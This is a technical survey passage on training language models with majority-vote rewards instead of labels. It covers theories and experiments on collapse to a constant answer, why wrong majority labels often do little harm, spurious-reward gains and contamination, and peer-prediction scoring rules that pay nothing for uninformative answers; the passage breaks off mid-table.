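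Collapse happens when the push overcomes the preferences of the questions that lean the other way. If chance provides a starting push of size $\delta$, this requires growth of roughly $1/\delta$, which gives a critical number of questions:

$$Q_c\approx\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2L}.$$

The threshold in Ding's simulations was $\lambda^2QL\approx2.6$, or about 13-fold growth. In the example, that gives $2.6/(0.01\times0.514)\approx506$ questions. Simulations with exactly these values gave 536.

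The two numbers are not independent, because Ding estimated the constant from a group of simulations that included this case. Across different couplings and starting values, the estimates of the constant ranged from 2.1 to 3.6, which would put the threshold here between about 410 and 700. The similarity to He and colleagues' result, a threshold between 128 and 512, also depends on setting the coupling to 0.1, and nobody has measured that coupling in a language model.

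### What moves the threshold

In the simulations, half of the questions began with a majority for "yes" and half with a majority for "no", and the majority was right on 80% of them. Below the threshold, accuracy stayed near 80%. Above it, every question ended up with the same answer, the reward reached 0.999, and accuracy fell to 50%. Near the threshold, runs with identical settings could end either way, and chance decided which within about the first 100 of 300 passes over the questions.

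| What Ding changed | Critical number of questions |
|---|---|
| Coupling, from 0.28 down to 0.035 | from 60 to 5,750 |
| Starting log-odds, from 0.15 up to 1.1 | from 189 to 8,740 |
| Questions per batch, from 8 to 128 | from 355 to 765 |
| Responses per question under GRPO, from 3 to 16 | from 548 to 1,557 |

Batch size matters little because it changes only the starting push, and the formula depends on the logarithm of that push. Starting confidence matters much more. When every question started with confidence above 1.32, none changed its answer in any run, even with 16,384 questions. But a minority of undecided questions can be enough to cause a collapse. A population with 70% of its questions starting at 2 and 30% at 0.3 collapsed once it had about 14,700 questions.

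Ding's result for the number of responses per question seems to conflict with language-model experiments by He and colleagues. In those experiments, runs with 32 responses per question collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer lasted a full pass over the DAPO dataset. Ding adjusted the step size so that the drift was about equally strong for every group size. He and colleagues changed only the number of responses, so a more reliable vote could make each update more effective. They also measured how soon a large set collapses, whereas Ding measured how large a set has to be.

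The threshold also depends on the optimiser. Ding's main simulations used plain gradient descent. With Adam, a common optimiser for language models that adjusts the step size for each parameter, the threshold was about nine times as high at the same coupling. The figure of 506 is therefore not a practical limit on training set size.

### When shared parameters protect the answers

Shared parameters can also make a collapse less likely. If a model learns a method on one question that makes it more certain of its existing answers to others, all the questions settle faster and leave the push less time to grow. Ding represents this with a second, protective coupling. The exponent $\lambda^2QL$ then becomes

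$$L\,\frac{Q\,k_{\text{shared}}}{k_{\text{own}}+Q\,k_{\text{protective}}}.$$

Each $k$ measures the effect of an update on one question. $k_{\text{own}}$ is the part of the effect on that question's log-odds that no other question shares. $k_{\text{shared}}$ is the effect that moves all questions toward the same answer, and $k_{\text{protective}}$ is the effect that moves each question toward the answer it already prefers. In the simpler model, these three values are 1, $\lambda^2$ and 0, respectively.

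As the number of questions grows, the exponent levels off at $L\,k_{\text{shared}}/k_{\text{protective}}$. If that limit is below about 2.6, no training set is large enough to cause a collapse. In the example above, keeping the limit that low requires a protective effect of at least about 0.002, a fifth of the shared effect. In Ding's simulations, no run with up to 32,768 questions collapsed when the protective effect was 0.0025, but 44% of the runs with 32,768 questions collapsed when it was 0.0016.

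### Tests on a small Transformer

Ding then tested the theory on a two-layer Transformer, a tiny version of the kind of network used in language models. The network reads six digits and decides whether the first three add up to more than the last three. Ding trained it with labels until it was between 82% and 92% accurate, then continued training it using majority votes instead of labels. Ding did 924 runs in all.

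An ordinary version of the network became more likely to collapse as the training set grew. In one setting, none of six runs collapsed with 16 questions, but all six did with 512 or more. Less confident networks also collapsed more often. When Ding raised the sampling temperature from 1 to 3, which makes answers more random, collapses rose from 29 to 37 out of 42 runs.

Ding also built a version without the shared direction. It runs the network twice, swapping the two halves of the input the second time, and subtracts the second output from the first, so a change that adds the same amount to every output cancels. None of the 168 runs collapsed. Ding then restored a shared direction by adding one bias parameter to the output. With a weak bias, 132 of 168 runs collapsed. When the bias had an effect at least as large as a question's effect on itself, 335 of 336 did.

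The result without the bias follows partly from the design. The network must reverse its answer when the halves of an input are swapped, so it can't give the same answer to all possible inputs. It could count as collapsed only by fitting a training set that rarely includes both versions of a question. The runs with the added bias are more informative because they show that majority voting usually produces a constant answer when the network can give one.

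The theory was less successful at predicting individual outcomes. For each network, Ding measured the couplings and the starting log-odds before training without labels, then ran the simple model with those values. A prediction counted as right if it was on the same side of 50% as the observed share of collapses. By this measure, 71% of the predictions were right, while always predicting a collapse would have been right 73% of the time.

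The predictions also underestimated the risk of collapse, giving an average probability of 46% when 71% of runs collapsed. However, they ranked the runs well. In a random pair of one collapsed and one stable run, the collapsed run had the higher predicted risk about 87% of the time. Much of this success came from assigning low risk to networks without a shared direction, which were very unlikely to collapse.

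The errors arise partly because the couplings change during training. In one network with a weak bias, the protective coupling fell from 0.42 to 0.07 of the question's own effect during the first pass, while the shared coupling only halved. But the couplings changed much less in the ordinary networks, which also collapsed more often than predicted. One of these started so confident that its $L$ was 0.000, which should have ruled out almost any growth, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed.

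### A bonus for varied answers

If a constant answer is the problem, an obvious remedy is to reward variety across questions. Ding adds a marginal-entropy bonus to the training objective:

$$b\,H(\bar p).$$

Here $\bar p$ is the average probability of "yes" over a batch of questions, $H$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no choice with that probability, and $b$ is the weight of the bonus. Entropy is highest when $\bar p$ is one half, so the bonus has no effect while the answers are balanced. If a push shared across the questions moves $\bar p$ toward "yes", the bonus pushes it back toward one half.

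With the bonus, a small push grows at a rate proportional to

$$F'(a)-4b\,[p(1-p)]^2,$$

where $p$ is now the probability of the preferred answer. At an even split, this equals $1/8-b/4$, which is negative when $b$ exceeds one half. More confident questions need a smaller weight, so any $b$ above one half is enough. In simulations of the simple model, a weight of one half prevented every collapse, and accuracy ended at about 78%.

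In the Transformer, the bonus stopped the constant answer but didn't preserve accuracy. Ding tested it on an ordinary network that was 82% accurate before it was trained without labels. Seven of eight runs collapsed without the bonus, two of eight with a weight of 0.25, and none of 24 with a weight of one half or more. Accuracy still fell to about 50%. The network had become very certain of its answers and gave "yes" and "no" about equally often, but its answers didn't depend on which sum was larger.

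A real network has many shared directions besides the one that moves every answer toward "yes". Another might move half of the questions toward "yes" and the other half toward "no", based on some irrelevant feature of the digits. Such a change leaves $\bar p$ at one half, so the bonus doesn't counteract it, and the push can grow as before. In the initial network, the uniform direction had a strength of 14,500 and the next three had strengths of 5,100, 2,500 and 2,300, compared with only 94 for a single question's effect on itself.

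The mutual information defined earlier helps explain the result. The majority-vote reward lowers the entropy of the answers to each question, and the bonus raises the entropy of the answers pooled across questions, so together they push toward high mutual information between questions and answers. But a network can reach the maximum by dividing the questions into any two equal groups, even if the division is no more accurate than chance. An equal split is also the wrong target if most of the correct answers are "yes".

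### From yes-or-no questions to language models

Ding did not test a pretrained language model. The best evidence that something similar happens in one comes from *Don't Peek at the Answer*, the study in which Qwen3-1.7B-Base came to answer 1 to almost everything. It found that the model's divergence from the starting model rose sharply on answer tokens and much more slowly on reasoning tokens. In one response, a model trained by majority vote had to add the positions of a graph's two vertical asymptotes. It correctly worked out $-5/3$, then gave 1 as its final answer.

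This also suggests why a penalty for drifting from the starting model gives little protection. The penalty adds up over all the tokens in a response, and a final answer has only a few, so changing the answer alone incurs a much smaller penalty than changing the reasoning. In He and colleagues' experiments, such a penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. *Don't Peek at the Answer* instead excludes the answer tokens from the update, and training remained stable.

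The same study gives its own argument for a constant answer. Suppose the score of answer $k$ to question $x$ is

$$\ell_k(x)=\mathbf w_k^\top\mathbf h(x)+b_k,$$

where $\mathbf h(x)$ is the network's internal representation at the point where it gives the answer, $\mathbf w_k$ is a set of weights for that answer, and $b_k$ is a bias that doesn't depend on the question. Whenever answer $k$ wins a split vote, training raises $b_k$, which makes $k$ more likely on every question and helps it win further votes. Once every response is $k$, all advantages are zero and the update stops.

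This argument shows that a constant answer can sustain itself, but not that training has to reach it. It holds the other scores fixed when it raises $b_k$, and it doesn't explain why the number of questions matters. Qwen3-1.7B-Base also has no separate output biases, but this is a smaller problem because any part of $\mathbf h(x)$ that is the same for all questions can act as a bias. Ding's ordinary Transformer had no output bias either, yet its shared coupling was strong because of such a shared part.

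The set-size experiment is less direct evidence for Ding's theory. He and colleagues tracked rewards and accuracy but did not compare answers across questions, so the runs on 512 questions may not all have ended in a constant answer. The threshold also differs between experiments. Zuo and colleagues achieved large gains on MATH-500 by training on 500 questions, almost as many as the 512 DAPO questions that always led to collapse. MATH-500 is easier and their model was stronger, so more of the questions may have started with a clear favourite answer. Ding's theory predicts a higher threshold in that case, but nobody measured the couplings in either experiment.

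Comparisons between models give mixed support. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, majority voting raised Qwen3-14B-Base's accuracy on a mathematics test from 76.3% to 79.8%, but after ten passes it had fallen to 75.1%. The smaller model's accuracy fell much more. But He et al. found that Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed sooner than Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Size is a poor proxy for confidence, and neither study measured how many questions were undecided at the start.

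Some evidence from real language models suggests that measurements before training can be useful for smaller groups of questions. Hwang and colleagues trained up to 64 multiple-choice questions together, and their simulations still predicted the final answers better than a regression fitted to the outcomes. But the questions were of the same simple kind as in their single-question runs, and 64 is below the sizes at which He and colleagues saw collapse. Ding proposes measuring the couplings in a small pretrained model and checking whether they predict its threshold. The theory also suggests training on small groups of questions, or starting with those the model is already confident about, but Ding has tested neither approach.

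## Why wrong majority votes often do little harm

Shared parameters can also let a model improve on one question by training on others. In Zuo and colleagues' experiments, training turned some wrong majority answers into right ones, which should be rare if the votes on a question affected only the model's answers to that question. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, by Wilson, Huang and Huang, gives the most detailed explanation. Training adds up the gradients of all the questions in a batch and changes the parameters once. A wrong label therefore does much harm only if other wrong labels push the parameters in the same direction.

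### The influence of other questions

Wilson and colleagues measured how strongly questions affect one another in Qwen3-1.7B-Base. A small step along a question's own gradient changed the model's output for that question only 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as a step along another question's gradient. In a batch of 64 to 128 questions, the other questions together therefore affect a question's output much more than its own gradient does. A question's own gradient accounted for less than 0.4% of the change in its output, both in this model and in Qwen3-4B-Base.

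The first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base included 76 questions with a wrong majority answer. Wilson and colleagues estimated that the majority-vote update would still raise the chance of a correct answer on 82% of them.

### Shrinkage and misdirection

Let $G_{\text{gold}}$ be the sum of a batch's gradients under the gold reward and $G_{\text{mv}}$ the sum under the majority-vote reward. The two differ only because of questions with a wrong majority answer. Wilson and colleagues split the majority-vote update into two parts:

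$$G_{\text{mv}}=(1-\beta)\,G_{\text{gold}}+E_\perp.$$

The shrinkage $\beta$ is the fraction of the gold update that is lost under majority voting. The misdirection $E_\perp$ is the part of the majority-vote update at right angles to the gold update. As long as $\beta$ is below 1, shrinkage only shortens the step, much like a lower learning rate, while misdirection changes its direction.

The size of the misdirection depends on error coherence, $\rho_e$, which is roughly the average cosine between the errors of different questions. If errors point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and the sum of 100 of them is only about ten times as long as one. If they share a direction, their sum eventually grows in proportion to their number. For a batch of $B$ questions, of which a share $\varepsilon$ have wrong labels, Wilson and colleagues derive

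$$\frac{\|E_\perp\|^2}{\|G_{\text{gold}}\|^2}=\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}.$$

Here $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical lengths of one question's error and one question's gold gradient, and $\rho_g$ is the coherence of the gold gradients. If $\rho_e$ is zero, misdirection shrinks toward zero relative to the gold update as the batch grows, whatever the share of wrong labels. If $\rho_e$ is positive, misdirection levels off above zero, however large the batch.

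The next table gives the length of the misdirection as a fraction of the gold update when 30% of labels are wrong. It assumes that errors are as long as gold gradients and that $\rho_g$ is 0.022, a value measured in Qwen3-4B-Base.

| Questions in the batch | Unrelated errors | Errors as coherent as the gold gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 256 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

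Without shrinkage, a ratio of 0.30 turns the update by about 17 degrees. A single turn of this size matters little, but the same turn at every step can add up.

### Measurements on five models

To find out which case applies to majority voting, Wilson and colleagues computed the gradient of every response in a batch. This let them calculate the update that any reward would produce from the same responses.

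Even two gold updates point in rather different directions if they come from different questions. The researchers therefore split the questions into halves, $\mathcal A$ and $\mathcal B$, and corrected for this variation:

$$c_\infty=\frac{\cos(G_{\text{mv}}^{\mathcal A},G_{\text{gold}}^{\mathcal B})}{\sqrt{\cos(G_{\text{gold}}^{\mathcal A},G_{\text{gold}}^{\mathcal B})\,\cos(G_{\text{mv}}^{\mathcal A},G_{\text{mv}}^{\mathcal B})}}.$$

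A corrected cosine of 1 means that the two rewards produce the same direction on average. Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.

| Model | Gold with gold | Majority vote with gold | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
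| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

All five values are 1 within error. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the coherence of majority-vote errors was at most 0.0004, about the same as for random rewards.

Wilson and colleagues then deliberately corrupted the gold rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. In one version, they reversed some rewards at random. In another, they marked the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right.

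| Share of rewards reversed | Corrected cosine, at random | Corrected cosine, by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Reversing each reward with probability $\varepsilon$ multiplies the average gold update by $1-2\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is 30%, the update keeps its direction but has only 40% of its original length. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches a similar result by subtracting the share of incorrect responses that earn a reward from the share of correct responses that do. Noise only slows learning if this difference is positive, but wrong answers come to dominate if it is negative. For random reversals, the difference is $1-2\varepsilon$.

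Majority voting gave the wrong reward to only 7.5% of the responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. That low rate cannot fully explain why the majority-vote update aligned well with the gold update, because reversing the rewards of 10% of responses, chosen by response length, lowered the corrected cosine to 0.77. These comparisons exclude questions whose responses are all right or all wrong, since the gold reward produces no update there. When Wilson and colleagues added such questions back for Qwen3-4B-Base, the misdirection in the batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75 of the gold update's length. The corrected cosine was still 0.985, so the added error was mostly noise without a common direction.

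How far an update turns depends on more than the coherence of the errors. A learned reward model's errors had a coherence of 0.054, higher than that of the length rule's errors, yet its corrected cosine was 0.98. Some of its errors probably lay along the gold direction, where they would change only the length of the step.

### Twenty steps of training

Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base with each reward, giving both runs the same 256 new questions at each step. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, the misdirection had fallen from 0.43 to 0.24 and the corrected cosine was still 1.00. They write that the two updates match at every checkpoint they examined. But at step 10 the corrected cosine was too unstable to report, and the uncorrected one had dropped from 0.93 to 0.81, which they cannot explain.

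Majority voting also corrected answers to questions outside the training set. Of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems, 66 had a wrong majority answer before training. After 20 steps, 13 of these had a correct one, about three times as many as expected from drawing new samples. Only three of the other 68 went from right to wrong.

On all of MATH-500, majority-vote rewards raised the accuracy of single responses by 23.7 points, about 90% of the 26.2-point gain from gold rewards. But they raised maj@64 only from 74.7% to 77.2%, about a quarter of the gain from gold rewards, which raised it to 84.5%. Doubling the batch did not close the gap in a comparison at step 10, so noise within each batch is probably not the main cause.

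Errors may build up from one step to the next. Over nine steps, the average cosine between the errors of different steps was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for gold gradients. The total error grew as the number of steps to the power 0.594, slightly faster than the power of about 0.540 expected from random directions.

### Training on questions with wrong majorities

In an extreme test, He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on only 32 DAPO questions, chosen because the model's majority answer to each was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. In the early steps, at most one or two of the 32 majority answers were right, and after step 100 none were. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC still rose.

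In a smaller experiment, He and colleagues trained the model on six MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with a certainty reward that mostly favoured wrong responses. The model's answers to two other problems went from wrong to right. The same had happened when they trained on those two problems directly, so the model was probably already close to solving them. They conclude that sharpening on one question can help with another if the model's confidence on the other question is a good guide to correctness.

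Cancellation cannot explain the run on 32 questions, because that run had almost no correct labels to set the direction of the updates, so the updates toward wrong answers must have contained something useful. Wilson and colleagues' measurements support this. On questions where Qwen3-4B-Base started with a wrong majority, the majority-vote gradients still shared a direction, with a coherence of 0.009, compared with 0.007 for the gold gradients.

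One likely shared component is learning to finish with a readable answer. A response without one gets no reward, whether the label is right or wrong. In the gold-reward run, the share of responses with a readable answer rose from 67% at step 1 to 84% at step 8. Wilson and colleagues didn't compare a reward for format alone, so their results don't show how much of the common direction is formatting.

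### Gains from rewards that ignore correctness

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five rewards, including a format reward. Before training, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 was 49.4%.

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| A majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
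| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Coin-toss rewards produced most of the gain, so a large gain on this model and test is weak evidence that the votes contain useful information. The wrong-label and coin-toss rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. Zuo and colleagues' method often failed on these families too, although their own paper reported gains for a Llama model.

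Shao and colleagues trace part of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code that it could not run. Before training, 65% of its responses contained such code. Those responses were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with the weak and meaningless rewards raised the share of responses with code to about 90% or more. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4% without any training.

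It is less clear why random rewards have any effect, since their average advantage is zero. In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, which limits how far one update can raise a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but a probability of 0.85 could rise to 1 without reaching the limit. Clipping would therefore favour what the model already tends to write.

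Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. In their runs, the same model often improved without clipping, and when clipping was used, it affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Random rewards also raised a distilled Llama model's accuracy from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable. Chen and colleagues argue that stronger models benefit because random rewards mislead them less. Their formula explains why stronger models' accuracy fluctuates less, but not why it rises, because the average signal in favour of correct responses is zero however strong the model is.

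### Memorised problems and mislabelled data

Some of the gains may come from remembered test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem's text. The model completed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems, 42% of AMC problems and 20% of AIME 2024 problems word for word. Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8% of the MATH-500 problems and none of the others. Neither model completed any problems from a newer set. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) links the gains from meaningless rewards to particular layers, where training switches the model from reasoning to recall.

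Wu and colleagues then trained the Qwen model on randomly generated arithmetic, which it could not have memorised. Correct rewards produced steady gains, while random rewards and rewards for wrong majority answers produced small, unstable gains at best. These results weaken the case for learning from wrong labels, but not necessarily the case for majority voting, which normally mixes wrong labels with right ones.

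Low starting scores can also exaggerate the gains. Wu and colleagues found that much of the Qwen model's improvement only brought it back to the accuracy it had without its chat template, the standard text placed around a question. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model prompted with a few worked examples, which requires no training.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked the supposedly wrong labels that Shao and colleagues had used and found that at least 16% were correct, because a problem had several valid answers or the same answer appeared in another form. Training on the remaining labels gave accuracy 8.5% to 10% lower than training on correct ones did, and was no better than rewarding format alone. Even when only 10% of labels were wrong, accuracy fell by 1.5%.

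This seems to contradict the finding that 30% random reversals leave the direction intact. But Wilson and colleagues reversed the rewards of individual responses and measured single updates. Zhu and Kang gave each affected question one wrong answer from the model's own responses and kept it for three passes over the data. Zhu and Kang's labels are closer to those of majority voting, and errors had time to accumulate.

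Contamination and formatting explain much of the gain on older tests, particularly for Qwen models. They are weaker explanations for the close match between majority-vote and gold gradients in Llama models, and for the larger improvement in maj@64 under gold rewards.

### When errors begin to share a direction

Wilson and colleagues' results are compatible with collapse because both depend on how coherent the errors are across questions. In Ding's theory, collapse begins when the questions no longer push a shared parameter in directions that cancel out. Wilson and colleagues measured coherence only early in training, when wrong answers still differed from question to question. They did not analyse the stage after step 15, when the entropy of their majority-vote run rose sharply.

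The small alignment between errors at different steps would not cause a collapse by itself. If it stayed at 0.030, the shared part of the error would outweigh the random part after about 30 steps. But the accumulated error would settle at a fixed fraction of the accumulated signal, because the gold gradients are much better aligned with each other. A collapse requires the errors to become more aligned or the useful signal to weaken. Both can happen once a model starts giving the answer "1" to many different questions, because the wrong labels then all reward that answer.

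A model may start out with a misconception that leads it to apply the same faulty rule to many questions. Each wrong majority answer then reinforces that rule. Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail in such cases, but they tested only mathematics problems on which the errors were specific to each question.

Repeated questions are another risk, since the same wrong answer can win the vote on every pass. But repetition is neither necessary nor sufficient for a collapse. Shafayat and colleagues' DAPO run collapsed during its first pass through the questions, while He and colleagues' runs stayed stable despite repeating the same 32 questions.

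Over long runs, even weakly aligned errors can build up, and outdated labels weaken the signal that opposes them. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues relabelled the responses with majority answers from the untrained model. These labels were right on 33% of questions, almost as often as the current model's 35%, but they produced only 63% of the gold update, compared with 98% for the current model's labels. Wilson and colleagues recommend taking labels from the current model and training on new, varied questions.

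## Scoring rules that pay nothing for a constant answer

Two raters who always say A agree just as often when they describe different pictures as when they describe the same one. Honest raters agree more often about the same picture than about different ones. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) proposes a payment based on the difference between these two rates of agreement.

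### Subtracting agreement on different questions

One rule gives two raters 1 point if their reports match on a picture both have seen. It then takes one other picture from each rater, a different one for each, and subtracts 1 point if their reports on those two pictures match. The raters must not know which pictures can earn the point and which can lose it.

In the earlier example with clear pictures, honest raters match 80% of the time and each sees A 70% of the time. On two different pictures their reports are independent, so they match with probability $0.7^2+0.3^2=0.58$. Honest raters therefore earn $0.8-0.58=0.22$ on average. If both always say A, they earn $1-1=0$. If one always says A and the other is honest, they match 70% of the time on the same picture and on different pictures, so they also earn 0 on average.

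With the blurred pictures, honest raters score $0.6-0.58=0.02$. Simple output agreement gave each rater a reason to lie, and the subtraction removes it, though only by a small margin.

If both raters answer the same $N$ questions, the organiser can use every comparison at once. Kong, Ma and Wu (2019), in *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust*, write this version as

$$\frac1N\sum_{i}\mathbf 1[a_i=b_i]-\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\mathbf 1[a_i=b_j],$$

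where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two raters' reports on question $i$.

Dasgupta and Ghosh wanted to reward effort as well as honesty. In their model each object is truly good or bad, a careful rater judges it correctly with probability $p$, and a careless one guesses. If a share $h$ of the objects is good, two equally careful and honest raters each earn

$$2(2p-1)^2\,h(1-h)$$

per object. (The paper leaves out the factor of 2, which doesn't affect its argument.) A guesser has $p=1/2$ and earns nothing. With $p=0.9$, the payment is 0.32 when half the objects are good but only 0.06 when 95% are, because there is little to learn about objects that are nearly all alike.

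Honest reporting is also the equilibrium with the highest payment. Every strategy for reporting a two-valued signal is a random mixture of four: reporting it, reversing it, always saying "good" and always saying "bad". Because the payment is linear in the mixture, Dasgupta and Ghosh only had to compare those four to show this.

### More than two possible answers

The subtraction can reward the wrong behaviour when some answers resemble each other. Suppose raters label photographs as ape, monkey or leopard and often confuse the first two. The table shows how much more often each pair of signals occurs on the same photograph than on two different ones. The numbers are invented, and apes and monkeys each make up a quarter of what a rater sees.

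| First rater sees | Second sees ape | Second sees monkey | Second sees leopard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ape | +0.0875 | +0.0275 | −0.115 |
| Monkey | +0.0275 | +0.0875 | −0.115 |
| Leopard | −0.115 | −0.115 | +0.23 |

Honest raters score 0.405, the sum of the diagonal. If both raters say "ape" for both apes and monkeys, their score also includes the two entries of 0.0275 and rises to 0.46.

Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, checked how common this problem is, using peer grades from online courses on 104 questions. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule is safe if one rater giving a grade makes every other grade less likely from a second rater. This condition held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with more. For example, a grader who gives an essay 2 out of 5 has reason to expect another grader to give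 it a 3.

Their remedy, the correlated agreement mechanism, counts two reports as matching whenever the table entry for that pair is positive. "Ape" and "monkey" then match, and honest raters score 0.46 without merging anything. No strategy can do better, because honest reporting includes every positive entry and no negative one. A constant report still scores zero, because it gives the same score to every entry in a column, and the entries in each row and column sum to zero.

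The organiser needs to know only the signs in the table. If the signs are unknown, the organiser can estimate them from the reports, but this requires many more questions and makes honesty only approximately the best strategy.

Merging "ape" and "monkey" now brings no gain or loss. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) excludes such ties by requiring that no two rows and no two columns have the same pattern of signs. This table fails that condition because its first two rows have the same pattern. Shnayder and colleagues prove that for tables of exactly this form, no way of scoring pairs of reports makes honesty strictly better than every alternative, even if the organiser knows all the numbers.

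### Paying for mutual information

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, start from a more general idea. They pay each rater the mutual information between the rater's own report $X$ and another rater's report $Y$:

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}\Pr(x,y)\,\ln\frac{\Pr(x,y)}{\Pr(x)\Pr(y)}.$$

For the clear pictures this is

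$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.49}+2\times0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.21}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.09}\approx0.13$$

nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If either report is constant, the two are independent and the payment is zero.

A rater cannot raise this payment by altering the report, because of the data processing inequality. The rater produces the altered report $X'$ from $X$, perhaps with some private randomness, so once we know $X$, $X'$ gives no further information about $Y$. Together, $X$ and $X'$ therefore contain as much information about $Y$ as $X$ does alone, and $X'$ by itself can't contain more than the pair. For instance, if a rater who sees B says A half the time, the payment falls from 0.13 to 0.05 nats.

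The argument holds whatever the other rater does, so honesty is always a best strategy. Mutual information can also reward raters for keeping apes and monkeys as separate labels. For the table above, honest raters would earn 0.540 nats, and raters who merged the two labels would earn 0.525.

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule is closely related. If we replace the logarithmic formula with the sum of $|\Pr(x,y)-\Pr(x)\Pr(y)|$, the clear pictures score 0.44, exactly twice the earlier 0.22.

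The formula needs probabilities, but the organiser sees only one pair of reports per question. Kong and Schoenebeck assume a very large number of questions. With few questions, the estimate is too high on average. For example, two raters who toss coins independently on ten yes-or-no questions appear to share roughly 0.05 nats of information. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) explains that, whatever formula is used, no fixed number of questions gives an estimate that is right on average, because mutual information is not a polynomial in the probabilities.

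### A determinant, and a question about other people

Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, found a measure of information that is a polynomial. Write the joint probabilities as a matrix $U$ and take its determinant. For the clear pictures,

$$\det U=0.6\times0.2-0.1\times0.1=0.11.$$

If either rater gives a constant answer, the determinant is zero. Altering a report multiplies $U$ by a matrix whose determinant lies between −1 and 1, so it can only shrink the determinant or change its sign. To remove the sign, the organiser splits the questions into two groups, counts the pairs of reports in each group, and multiplies the determinants of the two tables of counts. After rescaling, the average payment is $(\det U)^2$, or 0.0121 here.

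With $C$ possible answers, $2C$ questions are enough, which means four for yes-or-no questions and eight for questions with four options. Earlier rules that made honesty the best strategy regardless of how others behaved needed infinitely many. But the determinant becomes tiny as the number of options grows. With ten options, it can't exceed one ten-billionth. It is also zero whenever one signal adds no information beyond the others.

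Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum (2004) needs only one question. Each person answers it and predicts how everyone else will answer. The method pays for accurate predictions and for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) describes two weaknesses in the method. Its guarantees require the number of people to grow without limit, and they establish only that honesty pays at least as much in total as other equilibria, so many others could pay just as much.

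| Rule | Questions | Raters | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | 2 or 3 | 2 | two possible answers, with positively correlated signals |
| Correlated agreement | 2 or 3 | 2 | the signs of the correlations, or many more questions |
| Mutual information | very many | 2 | enough data to estimate probabilities |
| Determinant | $2C$ | 2 | signals that each carry distinct information |
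| Bayesian Truth Serum | 1 | very many | predictions, and shared beliefs before anyone sees a signal |

The first four rules also assume that the questions are alike, so that a rater has no reason to treat one differently from another before seeing them. The determinant rule requires each rater to use the same strategy on every question. Correlated agreement does not need that assumption if every rater gets the questions in a random order, because its payment depends only on the rater's average strategy.

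### Swapped labels

None of these rules gives honest raters a higher score than raters who agree to swap labels. If both raters report B for A and A for B, they get the same 0.22 or 0.13 nats as honest raters.

Without outside knowledge, no rule can always pay more for honesty than for swapping the two signals. If the signals changed places, raters would see B 70% of the time, and honest raters would send exactly the reports that swapping raters send in the original case. An organiser who can't tell the two cases apart must pay both groups the same, so honesty can't earn strictly more than swapping in both cases. Kong and Schoenebeck prove this in general and regard such swaps as unnatural, because they take as much effort as honesty and also require extreme coordination. In this example, a single fact, such as which signal is more common, would be enough to detect the swap.

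### The cheap-signal objection

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) raise a more damaging objection in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*. Anyone grading an essay can see its length, formatting and spelling mistakes with almost no effort. Reports based on these features would vary from essay to essay and agree well, yet might carry no information about quality.

Suppose our two raters ignore the pictures and say A whenever the file number is even. The table compares the average payments for clear pictures.

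| What the raters do | Output agreement | With subtraction | Mutual information | Determinant rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
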